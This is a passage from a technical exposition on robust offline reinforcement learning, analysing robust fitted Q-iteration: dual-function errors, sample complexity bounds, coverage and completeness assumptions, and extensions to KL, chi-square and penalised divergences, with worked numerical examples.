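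excess loss at η ≤ ½ p (η − η\*)².

If V(s') is uniform between 0 and 10, its density is 0.1. With ρ = 0.2, the best η is 8 and the worst-case value is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Moving η to 7 or 9 lowers the dual objective by only 0.05, to 3.15, and an error of 0.1 in η lowers it by 0.0005.

The quantile estimated from n records of this pair has a typical error of √(ρ(1 − ρ)/n)/p, which is 0.4 when n = 100. Squaring this error and multiplying by ½p gives an average excess loss of about 0.008. For general n, the average excess loss is about 0.8/n.

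The argument needs both an upper and a lower limit on the density. The upper limit ensures that a small error in η has little effect, and the lower limit ensures that the data can locate η\*, because a quantile is hard to find where few outcomes lie near it.

A physics simulator without added noise meets neither condition in the usual sense, because each state and action leads to one next state and V(s') has no density. The loss then has a sharp corner at the best η. With ρ = 0.2, the loss rises by 0.8 if η is one unit too low and by 0.2 if it is one unit too high.

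### Local Rademacher complexity

To extend the fast rate from one pair to a whole class, we need a measure of complexity that takes into account how close ERM already is to the best function. Ordinary Rademacher complexity lets the random signs pick any function in the class, including many that a few hundred records would rule out. Local Rademacher complexity allows only functions near the best one, f†:

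R({ f in F : average of (f − f†)² ≤ r }).

As r decreases, fewer functions remain and the complexity falls. The critical radius r\* is the value of r at which the upper bound on the local complexity equals r. Functions further from f† than this differ from it by more than the noise, so ERM does not select them.

For linear functions with d features, we can transform the features so that they are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. The functions within r of the best one then correspond to weight vectors within √r of the best weights, and the feature vectors have a mean squared length of d. Repeating the earlier argument gives a local complexity of at most √(dr/N), and setting this equal to r gives r\* = d/N. Duan and colleagues state the bound as 2d/N, which is 0.0002 with 100 features and a million records.

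They apply the idea to ordinary fitted Q-iteration, measuring error by the average squared difference between each fitted function and the Bellman update of the next one. Using ordinary Rademacher complexity, this squared error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of records per step, so the error itself shrinks only like n to the power −¼. Local complexity improves the two rates to 1/n and 1/√n. If ε is the squared error that the class cannot avoid and Δ combines the critical radii with a term for confidence, their bound is

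ε + c√(εΔ) + cΔ,

for some constant c. The middle term slows things down when the class fits badly. With ε = 0.01 and Δ = 0.0001, for example, √(εΔ) is 0.001, ten times Δ.

Kernels can have fast rates too, depending on how quickly their eigenvalues decline. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the data one independent direction in feature space accounts for. Suppose the first eigenvalue is ½ and each later one is half the one before. For functions of norm at most 10 and a million records, Duan and colleagues' formula then gives a critical radius of about 0.000055. A linear class with 27 features has about the same bound, even though the kernel has infinitely many directions.

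Squared error always has the curvature that this method needs, whereas the dual loss has it only where the density of V(s') near the quantile stays above some positive level. Suppose this holds, G is linear with d features, and the best dual function is in G. If the density at the quantile is p for every pair, the large-sample theory of quantile regression gives an average excess loss of about

ρ(1 − ρ)d/(2pN).

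With d = 100, p = 0.1, ρ = 0.2 and a million records, this is 0.00008. The average error of T_ĝ f is γ times as large, whereas the error of the regression step still shrinks like 1/√N. Under these conditions, learning the dual function would soon stop being the main source of error. But the density condition must hold for every candidate f that RFQI produces, and nobody can check that in advance.

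### Regression targets that tolerate errors in g

A second way to benefit from curvature, which doesn't require a fast rate for g, is to use an orthogonal estimator. Small errors in an auxiliary quantity, here the quantile, affect such an estimator only through their squares. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, build one for data, such as medical records, in which unrecorded factors influenced past decisions. Their uncertainty set limits the ratio between the true and the observed transition probabilities. The worst case is then a weighted average of the ordinary mean and the mean of the lowest outcomes, so they also have to learn a quantile for each state and action.

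An obvious regression target keeps each outcome if it lies below the estimated quantile and replaces it with zero otherwise. In the uniform example, the average of this target is 3.2 at the correct quantile of 8. At 7 it is 2.45, and at 9 it is 4.05. An error of 1 in the quantile therefore changes the result by about 0.8, and it can push the estimate above the true worst case. Bruns-Smith and Zhou add a correction that is zero on average at the correct quantile. For a quantile estimate g at level 1 − ρ, the corrected target is

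V·1[V ≤ g] − g·(1[V ≤ g] − (1 − ρ)) = (1 − ρ)g − (g − V)₊,

where 1[V ≤ g] is 1 if V ≤ g and 0 otherwise. Its average is 3.15 at both 7 and 9.

The right-hand side is the expression in RFQI's regression target. Bruns-Smith and Zhou list orthogonalisation as one difference between their algorithm and RFQI, but the dual formula already provides it. They note that their correction is equivalent to a well-known minimisation formula for conditional value at risk.

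Their simulation indicates how much the correction can matter. It has 25 state variables, a dataset of size 5,000 and four decisions, and it varies Λ, the factor by which hidden influences may change the odds of an action.

| Λ | Squared error of the value, uncorrected | Squared error of the value, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 5.25 | 11 | 0.56 |
| 8.5 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 433 | 2.7 |

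At Λ = 15, the uncorrected method chose a suboptimal action 8.2% of the time and the corrected one 0.004% of the time. The gap would probably be smaller for RFQI at a typical radius such as ρ = 0.2, because RFQI then keeps the lowest 80% of outcomes. At Λ = 15 the tail contains only one sixteenth of the outcomes, and dividing by that share magnifies every error.

Their theorem requires the error of the quantile function to shrink faster than n to the power −¼, uniformly over states. Its effect on the fitted values then shrinks faster than 1/√n. For a million records, these rates are about 0.03 and 0.001, so the quantile function can be much less accurate than the values. The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, a stable regression method, separate data for the two fits and a bounded density for the next state. The argument needs a bounded density for the value of the next state, which this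 last condition doesn't guarantee. If the fitted value function is flat over some region, perhaps because of clipping, many next states share one value and the density at that value is infinite.

Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, obtain a similar result for estimating the worst-case value of one fixed policy. Their uncertainty set lets the adversary multiply or divide each transition probability by at most Λ. They fit the quantile on one half of each batch of records and the values on the other half, and their bound depends on the square of the quantile error. The bound requires the value class to be complete under the robust Bellman operator. It does not require completeness under the plug-in operator for every possible quantile function, as earlier proofs did.

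They then make the final estimate insensitive to errors in the value function as well. This takes a third learned function, w, which says how much more often the policy would visit a state under the worst-case model than the dataset does. The estimator starts from the fitted value at the initial state and adds the average of w times the amount by which each record's target differs from the fitted value. Apart from ordinary sampling noise of order 1/√n, the remaining error is at most of the order of

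(error of w) × (error of the values) + (largest error of the values)² + (largest error of the quantiles)².

If the errors in all three functions shrink faster than n^(−1/4), sampling noise dominates and the estimate is approximately normally distributed. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors then gives a lower limit on the policy's worst-case value with about 95% confidence. The Rademacher bounds could give such a limit only with a far wider margin. The theorem assumes that w is bounded and that next-state values have a bounded density near the quantile. Bennett and colleagues say that the density condition is unnecessary for discrete values if a discrete version of the formula is used.

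In their test, with a one-dimensional state, two actions and 20,000 records, the combined estimator had the lowest mean squared error at every Λ. At Λ = 1, where there is no robustness, its error was 0.000005, compared with 0.00024 for the fitted values alone. At Λ = 2, 4 and 8, its error was only about 20%, 11% and 9% lower than that of the fitted values alone, and these differences were smaller than the variation between the ten repetitions.

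## How does an error in the dual function reach the learned policy?

An error in the dual function g changes the regression targets, which changes the next candidate and every later round of RFQI. The error can eventually change which action the policy picks.

### The algorithm line by line

RFQI takes a dataset of N recorded steps (sᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, sᵢ'), a class F of candidates and a class G of dual functions.

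1. Start from f₀ = 0.
2. Given fₖ, find the function gₖ in G with the lowest empirical dual loss.
3. Give each record the modified target yᵢ = rᵢ + γ { (1 − ρ) gₖ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − (gₖ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − Vₖ(sᵢ'))₊ }.
4. Find the function fₖ₊₁ in F with the lowest sum of squared differences between yᵢ and f(sᵢ, aᵢ).
5. After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, return the policy π_K, which picks the action with the highest f_K in each state.

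As before, the expression in braces is the value of the next state capped at gₖ, minus a charge of ρgₖ.

In the first round V is zero everywhere, so each record's dual loss is ρg and the best dual function is zero. If G contains the zero function, the first targets are the rewards. The cap and the ρg term begin to affect the targets in the second round.

For pair A, with ρ = 0.2, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the best dual variable is 10. A record whose next state has value 6 therefore gets the target 1 + 0.9 × (8 − 4) = 4.6.

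| V(s') | Probability | Ordinary target | Modified target, g = 10 | Modified target, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 5.32 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 5.32 |
| Average | | 7.48 | 5.68 | 4.60 |

With g = 10, the average target is 5.68, which is the exact robust update 1 + 0.9 × 5.2. With g = 6, it is 4.60. Least squares estimates the average target, so with g = 6 even a perfect regression would return a value 1.08 too low.

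### From value error to policy loss

Let Q\*(s, a) be the optimal robust value and π\* the optimal robust policy. The policy loss is the worst-case return of π\* minus the worst-case return of π_K, averaged over starting states.

Suppose in some state Q\* is 8 for a short step and 7.48 for a long stride, but f_K is 7.6 for the step and 7.7 for the stride. The policy π_K then takes the stride, whose Q\* is 0.52 lower. The errors of f_K at the two actions are 0.4 and 0.22, which add up to 0.62. The loss in Q\* from a wrong choice is never more than this sum, because π_K picks the stride only if f_K is at least as high for the stride as for the short step.

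The policy also makes mistakes in later states. In the worst-case return, the adversary's model determines which later states the policy reaches, and the dataset contains no records from that model. With a total variation set and a fail state, the missing records don't matter, because the adversary moves probability only to the fail state, where there is no error, and never gives any other next state more probability than P° does. The average error under the adversary's model is therefore at most the average error under P°. Panaganti and colleagues obtain the same inequality from the dual formula, in which changing V(s') by some amount changes (η − V(s'))₊ by at most that amount.

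Now follow π_K on the nominal model and add up the cost of its choices at every step h, with weight γʰ. If the average error of f_K is at most e under each of the resulting distributions, then

policy loss ≤ 2e/(1 − γ).

An average value error of 0.1 can thus reduce the learned policy's value by up to 2 when γ = 0.9. This inequality was well known for ordinary fitted Q-iteration, but Panaganti and colleagues had to derive a robust version.

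Their argument depends on the choice of distance. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar's penalised version covers a family of divergences, but it needs data that cover the policies' behaviour under the adversary's models as well as the nominal model. For total variation with a fail state, it too needs coverage only under the nominal model.

### How errors build up over the rounds

The next question is how large the error of f_K can be. Since TQ\* = Q\*, we can split the error after one round into three parts:

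Q\* − fₖ₊₁ = (TQ\* − Tfₖ) + (Tfₖ − T_g fₖ) + (T_g fₖ − fₖ₊₁), with g = gₖ.

The first bracket is the old error after one exact robust update, the second is the error in the dual function, and the third is the regression error.

For a distribution ν over state-action pairs, write eₖ(ν) for the average of |Q\* − fₖ| over ν. By the argument about the fail state, the average size of the first bracket over ν is at most γeₖ(ν'). To sample from ν', draw a pair from ν, let P° produce the next state, and take the action there at which Q\* and fₖ differ most. This gives

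eₖ₊₁(ν) ≤ γ eₖ(ν') + (average dual error over ν) + (average regression error over ν).

Both fits minimise losses averaged over μ, the data distribution, so their guarantees hold only under μ. To extend them to ν, Panaganti and colleagues assume a coverage condition, under which ν(s, a)/μ(s, a) never exceeds a constant √C. Any average error under ν is then at most √C times the average error under μ.

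The factor can be large. The pair discussed earlier makes up one record in a thousand, so its error of 9 adds only 0.009 to the average error under μ. If a policy spends half its time there, the ratio is 500 and the pair adds 4.5 to the average error under ν.

Applying the inequality K times, starting from an error of at most 1/(1 − γ), gives

e_K(ν) ≤ γᴷ/(1 − γ) + (√C/(1 − γ)) × (dual error + regression error),

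where both errors are now the largest that occur in any round, measured under μ. The bound multiplies an error by γ for each round that follows it. At γ = 0.9, an error from 20 rounds before the end counts for only 12% of its original size, so a poor dual function near the end does more damage than one near the start.

### Why the regression step uses Bernstein's inequality

Lemma 6 bounds the dual error at a rate of 1/√N. The regression step needs a different technique because its excess loss is a mean squared error. If that loss shrank at a rate of 1/√N, the root-mean-square error would shrink only at a rate of N^(−1/4).

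Fix f and g. Let y be the target of a record and t = (T_g f)(s, a) its conditional mean. Compared with t, a function f' has the excess squared loss

(f' − y)² − (t − y)² = (f' − t)(f' + t − 2y).

The average of this quantity, m, is the mean squared difference between f' and T_g f. If the absolute value of the second bracket never exceeds B, the average square of the excess loss is at most B²m. So when f' is close to T_g f, the excess loss is small on average and varies little from record to record.

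Hoeffding's inequality can't take advantage of this, since it uses only the range of the losses. Bernstein's inequality uses their average square. Apart from a smaller term, it bounds the gap between m and its sample average by

√(2B²m log(2|F|/δ)/N).

Suppose that F contains T_g f. The function that least squares picks then has a sample average of at most zero, so m is at most this gap. Dividing both sides by √m gives a root-mean-square error of at most

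B √(2 log(2|F|/δ)/N),

which has the desired rate. For finite classes, Bernstein's inequality thus does what local Rademacher complexity does for infinite ones.

If F doesn't contain T_g f, let ε_c be the largest mean squared distance, over all f in F and g in G, between T_g f and the nearest function in F. The full lemma, which keeps the smaller terms, states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every f and g satisfy

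regression error ≤ √(6ε_c) + (16/(ρ(1 − γ))) √(18 log(2|F||G|/δ)/N).

Here B = 16/(ρ(1 − γ)). The bound covers all pairs of functions at once because fₖ and gₖ both depend on the records that the regression uses. The bound also accounts for the overfitting described earlier, because any excess in the sample targets counts as regression error relative to T_g f.

### The guarantee for the policy

Combining the inequalities gives

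policy loss ≤ 2γᴷ/(1 − γ)² + (2√C/(1 − γ)²) × (dual error + regression error).

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from errors building up over the rounds, and the other from mistakes in the policy recurring at every step. The first term is the error left over from starting with the zero function, so it depends only on the number of rounds.

Theorem 1 of Panaganti and colleagues has a slightly different form. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

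policy loss ≤ γᴷ/(1 − γ)² + √C(√(6ε_c) + γε_dual)/(1 − γ)² + (16/(ρ(1 − γ)³)) √(18C log(2|F||G|/δ)/N).

The middle term is the error from using limited function classes, which more data can't reduce. The last term is the sampling error. The probability is 1 − 2δ because the bounds for the dual step and the regression step can each fail with probability δ.

This statement doesn't quite follow from the proof. It omits the factor of 2 from the policy-loss inequality. Its last term includes the sampling error of the regression but not that of the dual step (Lemma 6), which is too large for the existing constant to cover. When Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar restated the result for their penalised version in 2024, they kept both the factor of 2 and the dual step's sampling error. The correction changes the constants but not how the bound depends on N, C, ρ or γ.

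The table calculates the bound for the earlier inputs of γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.2, log|F| = log|G| = 100, δ = 0.05 and a million records, assuming that √C = 5 and that the function classes fit perfectly. The factor 2√C/(1 − γ)² is then 1,000. The last two rows use the narrower ranges for f and g that tightened the dual bound earlier, and the limit B shrinks with them, from 800 to 20.8 and then to 7.4.

| Constants | Dual error | Regression error | Bound on policy loss |
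|---|---|---|---|
| As in the two lemmas | 20.9 | 48.4 | 69,300 |
| All values at most 10 | 0.18 | 1.26 | 1,440 |
| All values at most 3.6 | 0.065 | 0.45 | 515 |

The printed Theorem 1 gives a bound of about 24,200 for the first row. No policy can lose more than 10, so none of these bounds is informative. Tighter constants help a great deal, but in the last row the factor of 1,000 still makes the bound useless, even though the two errors add up to only about half a unit.

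The term for the number of rounds is easier to control. At γ = 0.9, 2γᴷ/(1 − γ)² falls below 0.1 after 73 rounds, but 17 are enough because the extra discount from robustness also applies to errors. With exact updates, the largest error is multiplied by 0.72 in every round.

### How many records the guarantee requires

Setting the last term of Theorem 1 equal to a target loss α gives

N = 4,608 C log(2|F||G|/δ) / (ρ²(1 − γ)⁶α²).

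Panaganti and colleagues express the loss as ε/(1 − γ), so ε is a fraction of the highest possible return. For a fixed ε, the sample size grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁴, whereas for a fixed absolute loss it grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁶. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 therefore requires 16 times as many records to keep the same relative loss, or 64 times as many to keep the same absolute loss.

The number of records, N, also grows in proportion to C, the square of the density ratio. Doubling this ratio, which measures how far a policy can stray from the data, therefore quadruples N. N depends on the function classes F and G only through log|F| + log|G|, so doubling both logarithms doubles N, apart from the small contribution of δ.

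Panaganti and colleagues compare this with the known result for ordinary fitted Q-iteration, which has the same dependence on ε and γ. By their account, robustness adds a factor of 1/ρ² and the term log|G|. Clipping the dual variables removes the factor 1/ρ², just as it removed 1/ρ from the dual bound. The increase in the number of records needed is then essentially log|G|, which comes from having a second function to learn.

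### Dual errors only lower the values

The proof treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but the exact operator T_g can only underestimate the robust update. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar prove an inequality that separates the two. It sums, over the steps, the average amount by which the learned values fall below their robust update along the path of the optimal policy π\* and the average amount by which they exceed it along the path of the learned policy.

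A dual error by itself contributes only to the shortfall. It can make the policy avoid a good action by underestimating its value, but it can't make a bad action look better than it is. Dual errors therefore matter only at the state-action pairs that π\* visits under the nominal model.

For discounted problems, suppose that the regression is exact and that the iteration has settled at a function with f = T_g f. Then f never exceeds the worst-case value of its own greedy policy, and the same reasoning gives

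policy loss ≤ (√C/(1 − γ)) × dual error,

where √C now has to cover only π\*. With a dual error of 0.18 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1.8√C, compared with 36√C from the general bound.

Regression can overestimate or underestimate an action's value. If it overestimates the value of a rarely recorded action, the greedy policy will favour that action. Regression error is therefore the main reason the guarantee has to assume that the data cover policies other than the best one.

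### Which assumptions are new

| Condition | Ordinary fitted Q-iteration | RFQI |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every policy, on the nominal model | The same |
| Completeness | F is nearly closed under one operator | F is nearly closed under T_g for every g in G |
| Dual approximation | Not needed | G nearly contains a best dual function for every f in F |
| Fail state | Not needed | Needed |
| Independent records | Needed | Needed |

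Bruns-Smith and Zhou, whose robust method also relies on coverage and completeness, call the two assumptions standard but "certainly not innocuous".

Coverage has to hold for every policy because nobody knows in advance which one RFQI will return. This requirement can bring back the dependence on the number of states that function classes were meant to remove. Suppose there are 10,000 state-action pairs and that, for each of them, some policy visits it with probability 0.1 at some step. The data distribution must then give every pair a probability of at least 0.1/√C. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so √C is at least 1,000 and C is at least a million. C can stay small only when the environment is noisy enough, or the choice of actions limited enough, that no policy can visit a chosen pair with high probability.

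Offline learning in general can work with a weaker coverage condition. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how early theory required the data to cover every policy, while later methods needed coverage only of the optimal one. These later methods are pessimistic about actions that the data cover poorly. The 2023 paper also needs coverage only of the optimal policy, for tabular problems and a class of linear models, and it uses an uncertainty set to guard against gaps in the data. However, its method seeks a good policy for the nominal model, so the result doesn't remove the coverage condition from RFQI.

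Completeness is less intuitive, because it concerns updates of functions that may be far from the optimal value. A larger F can also satisfy it less well, since F must then contain good approximations to the updates of the new functions too. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar cite a hardness result showing that, in ordinary offline learning, it is not enough to assume that F contains Q\*, even when the data cover every policy. Robust learning is at least as hard, so they assume completeness as well.

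The robust version of completeness is stricter than closure under the exact robust operator T. Suppose that a state is a position s on a line, that the next position s' is uniform within a distance of 1 from s, and that V(s') = s'. With ρ = 0.2, the lowest 80% of next positions average s − 0.2. The exact robust update is therefore r + 0.72(s − 0.2), which is linear in s if the reward is constant. If g is 5 everywhere, the update T_g f rises with slope 0.9 up to s = 4, bends between s = 4 and s = 6, and is flat beyond that. A class of linear functions is therefore closed under T in this example, but not under T_g for this g.

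RFQI would rarely choose such a poor g if a better one were available, but the proof covers every g in G. Assuming completeness under T alone would weaken the result. If all values are at most 10, the gap between Tf and T_g f is at most 7.2 at any state-action pair, so its mean square is at most 7.2 times its average. With an average gap of 0.18, the root-mean-square gap could therefore be as large as 1.1, and this part of the regression error would shrink only like N to the power −¼. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues avoid the stricter condition when evaluating one fixed policy.

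An imperfect function class in either step loosens the bound on the policy loss, but the effects differ in size. With √C = 5 and γ = 0.9, a dual approximation error (ε_dual) of 0.01 can add 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 9 to the bound. A completeness error (ε_c) of 0.01 enters through √(6 × 0.01) ≈ 0.245 and can add 1,000 × 0.245 = 245. The two errors aren't quite comparable, because ε_c is a squared error and ε_dual is not. Still, a mean squared error of 0.01 is a good fit by ordinary standards, and here it makes the bound too large to be useful.

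Logs from a continuous run violate RFQI's independence assumption, as they do for ordinary fitted Q-iteration. The later paper *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* relaxes this assumption for the dual step, with a version of the operator bound that allows data collection to depend on earlier results. Ghosh and colleagues prove a bound that holds under each policy's own distribution, whereas RFQI's bound holds only under μ and needs coverage to extend to other policies.

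### Does the coverage condition include every distribution in the proof?

The proof uses many distributions, each generated by a policy that follows π_K on the nominal model for h steps and then takes one action from either π_K or π\*. For each earlier round of the algorithm, the policy takes one more step, choosing the action at which Q\* and that round's candidate differ most. Each distribution describes the policy's state and action at one particular time. The policy is usually non-stationary, since its rule for choosing actions changes from step to step.

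A coverage condition limited to stationary policies would not cover most of these distributions. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar explicitly include non-stationary policies in their condition, so it covers the changing rules.

A separate problem is that the proof needs coverage at single steps, while their condition for discounted problems concerns a policy's discounted occupancy, the average of its distributions over all steps with weight (1 − γ)γᵗ on step t. In the 2022 proof, Panaganti and colleagues stress that the two kinds of distribution are different, but they apply the same constant √C to the single-step distributions.

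Suppose that every policy passes through a checkpoint at step 20 and at no other time. With γ = 0.9, the checkpoint's discounted occupancy is 0.1 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.012. If the checkpoint makes up the same share of the data, the ratio of discounted occupancy to data share is 1. But the policy is at the checkpoint with probability 1 at step 20, so the ratio for that step is about 82.

The discounting in the policy-loss bound offsets part of this. The bound gives step 20 a weight of 0.12, and 0.12 × 82 is about 10, or 1/(1 − γ). Under the discounted condition, each term in the sum can therefore be as large as √C/(1 − γ) times the error, however late the step, so the terms no longer shrink geometrically. Cutting the sum off once the remaining rewards are negligible still gives a finite bound, but it is larger by roughly another factor of 1/(1 − γ), along with some logarithms.

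The simpler repair is to assume coverage at every step, for every non-stationary policy on the nominal model. That condition includes all the distributions in the recursion, so the bound above holds with its factor of 2√C/(1 − γ)². Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar already define the relevant distributions step by step in their analysis of tasks with a fixed number of steps. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration needs the same repair if its coverage condition uses discounted occupancy, because its proof unrolls the errors in the same way.

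## Does the method carry over to other distances between models?

Most of the construction carries over to any φ-divergence. Duality still replaces the search over models with a search over at most two numbers per state and action, and the interchange theorem replaces these numbers with functions of the state and action. Wrong functions can still only understate the worst-case value. However, the error bounds grow with the slope of the loss, which is never steep for total variation but can be very steep for other divergences.

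### Kullback-Leibler and chi-square

Here t(s') is the likelihood ratio from the duality proof. For the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, φ(t) = t log t. For the chi-square divergence, φ(t) = (t − 1)², so the divergence is the variance of the ratio under P°. The table gives the worst model for pair A under each distance, with ρ = 0.2.

| Model | Fail state (0) | V(s') = 2 | V(s') = 6 | V(s') = 10 | Expected value |
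|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 7.2 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 5.2 |
| KL | 0 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 5.15 |
| Chi-square | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 5.80 |

The three radii are on different scales, so the last column can't be used to rank the distances. How the adversary changes the probabilities is more informative. Under total variation, it takes probability only from the best outcome. Under KL, it multiplies each probability by a factor that falls exponentially with V(s'), and under chi-square by a factor that falls linearly with V(s') until it reaches zero.

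The duality theorem, turned round for the lowest value, gives

min E_P[V(s')] = max over λ > 0 and η of { η − λρ − λ E[φ\*((η − V(s'))/λ)] }.

For KL the conjugate is φ\*(y) = exp(y − 1). Setting the derivative in η to zero gives η = λ − λ log E[exp(−V(s')/λ)], and substituting this leaves a search over λ alone:

KL worst-case value = max over λ > 0 of { −λ log E[exp(−V(s')/λ)] − λρ }.

For chi-square, φ\*(y) = (1 + y/2)₊² − 1. Here we can shift η by 2λ and solve for λ, which leaves a search over η:

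chi-square worst-case value = max over η of { η − √( (1 + ρ) E[(η − V(s'))₊²] ) }.

As long as the adversary gives every outcome a positive probability, the worst-case value equals the mean minus √(ρ × variance). For pair A, it is 7.2 − √(0.2 × 9.76) = 5.80.

### Why a hard radius takes two dual functions

These formulas work well for a planner who knows P°, but ERM cannot use them because the logarithm and the square root are outside the expectation. If we apply the KL formula to a single recorded next state, the exponential and the logarithm cancel and leave V(s') − λρ. The best λ is then zero, and averaging over records gives 7.2 for pair A, which is the ordinary, non-robust expectation.

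Ghosh and colleagues therefore keep both numbers and learn two functions, a multiplier λ(s, a) and a shift η(s, a). The loss on one record is

λρ − η + λ φ\*((η − V(s'))/λ),

with both functions evaluated at the recorded pair. (Some of the paper's later formulas have sign errors. This version follows from its statement of the duality theorem.) The expectation is now outermost, so one next state per record is enough. Total variation with a fail state needs only one function because the best multiplier is then equal to the shift.

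### A penalty in place of a radius

Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar found it hard to analyse all φ-divergences together with a hard radius, so they made the adversary pay for distance instead. Their objective adds γλD(P, P°) to the reward at every step, where D is the divergence and the designer fixes λ in advance. For one state and action, the inner problem becomes

min over P of { E_P[V(s')] + λD(P, P°) } = max over η of { η − λ E[φ\*((η − V(s'))/λ)] }.

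This is the earlier dual without the term λρ and without the search over λ, so one dual function is enough.

For pair A with a KL penalty of λ = 5, the adversary changes the probabilities to about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, which lowers the expected value to 5.09. The divergence is 0.21, so the penalty adds 5 × 0.21 ≈ 1.06 and the penalised value is 6.15. A hard constraint with radius 0.21 would give the same worst-case model. For pair B, where V(s') is 4 or 8 with equal probability, the same λ leads to a divergence of only 0.07. A fixed penalty therefore corresponds to a different radius at every pair, and the radius is larger where changing the probabilities lowers the expected value more.

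Large λ and small ρ both reduce the problem to the ordinary one. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar call the exact relation between the two an open question, although for total variation they give λ = 1/ρ. This choice makes their error bound resemble the one for RFQI, but it does not make the two problems equivalent. For pair A with ρ = 0.2, for example, the matching multiplier is 10, whereas 1/ρ is 5.

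In the penalised total variation problem, moving a unit of probability from s' to the fail state lowers the expected value by V(s') but adds a penalty of λ, so the adversary moves all the probability from outcomes where V(s') exceeds λ. The penalised value is therefore the average of V(s') after capping each value at λ, and the best dual function is the constant λ. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration with capped values solves this problem without learning a dual function.

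Conditional value at risk also fits the framework. Its φ is zero for ratios up to 1/α and infinite above that, so the adversary incurs no penalty within the limit and can never exceed it, whatever λ is. The dual is the maximum over η of η − E[(η − V(s'))₊]/α. With α = 0.8, pair A's value is 6.5, the mean of its lowest 80% of outcomes. Its uncertainty set needs one dual function and no fail state.

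### The RPQ algorithm and its guarantee

Robust φ-regularized fitted Q-iteration (RPQ) has the same two steps per round as RFQI. Given the current candidate, it first finds the g in G with the lowest average of

ℓᵢ(g) = λ φ\*((g(sᵢ, aᵢ) − V(sᵢ'))/λ) − g(sᵢ, aᵢ),

and then fits the next candidate by least squares to the targets rᵢ − γℓᵢ(g).

The guarantee bounds the policy loss, now measured in the penalised objective, by the same combination of dual error and regression error as for RFQI. The distance enters through three constants: c₁ bounds the size of the loss, c₂ its slope in g, and c₃ the size of g. The dual error is at most

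2γc₂c₃ √(2 log|G|/N) + 5c₁ √(2 log(8|F|/δ)/N) + γε_dual.

For KL, with values between 0 and V_max, the constants are c₁ = λ(exp(V_max/λ) − 1), c₂ = exp(V_max/λ) + 1 and c₃ = V_max + λ. For chi-square, the constants grow only like powers of V_max/λ and λ. The next table gives the bound on the dual error for V_max = 10 and the usual inputs of a million records, log|F| = log|G| = 100, δ = 0.05 and no approximation error.

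| λ | Total variation | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 15.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 14.2 | 67 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 19.5 | 7,800 |

The regression error also depends on c₁. The proof bounds a squared quantity by 2/(1 − γ)² + 18(1 + γc₁), but the factor (1 + γc₁) should be squared. For KL with λ = 2, this correction raises the factor in front of the regression error's sampling term from about 71 to 1,130. The exponential order of the whole bound stays the same, because the dual error already grows that fast.

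For general divergences, the coverage condition includes the models the adversary might choose, which are all those with a divergence of at most 1/(λ(1 − γ)). The adversary never chooses a model beyond that limit, because the penalty would exceed the largest possible value. If a fall has probability 0.001 under P° and 0.9 under one of these models, the states that follow a fall can be 900 times as common under that model as in the data, and the coverage constant has to be large enough to allow for that ratio.

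### Where the exponential comes from

Substituting the best η into the penalised KL dual gives a closed form:

penalised KL value = −λ log E[exp(−V(s')/λ)].

The expectation inside the logarithm is an ordinary conditional mean, so least squares can estimate it directly from the targets exp(−V(sᵢ')/λ). Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar credit Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) with an algorithm that uses this structure. The algorithm needs no dual function, and its bound has no log|G| term.

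An exponential factor remains, however, because the conditional mean can be as small as exp(−V_max/λ) and taking the logarithm divides any error by that mean. A small error in the fit can therefore cause an error in the value λ exp(V_max/λ) times as large, or about 22,000 times when V_max = 10 and λ = 1.

Suppose the robot falls with probability 0.001, a fall is worth 0, and every other outcome is worth 10. With λ = 1, the adversary raises the probability of a fall to 0.96, and the penalised value is 6.86. A dataset of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no fall, in which case the estimated penalised value is 10. From the same dataset, the ordinary expectation would be estimated as 10 instead of 9.99. A better proof could therefore not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself.

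The dual loss has the same weakness. At the best η, its slope on a record is t(s') − 1, where t(s') is the likelihood ratio of the worst model. This ratio is the importance weight that duality seemed to have removed. For total variation with a fail state, it is between 0 and 1 at every recorded outcome of positive value, because all the extra probability goes to the fail state. For KL, it can reach exp(V_max/λ).

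The exponential bound on the ratio is a worst case. A next state's probability under the worst model is at most 1, so its ratio is also at most one divided by its nominal probability. More generally, if the nominal model reaches values within λ of the lowest possible one with probability q, no ratio exceeds e/q. The ratio can therefore be exponentially large only when such low values are rare under the nominal model.

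### When the multiplier approaches zero

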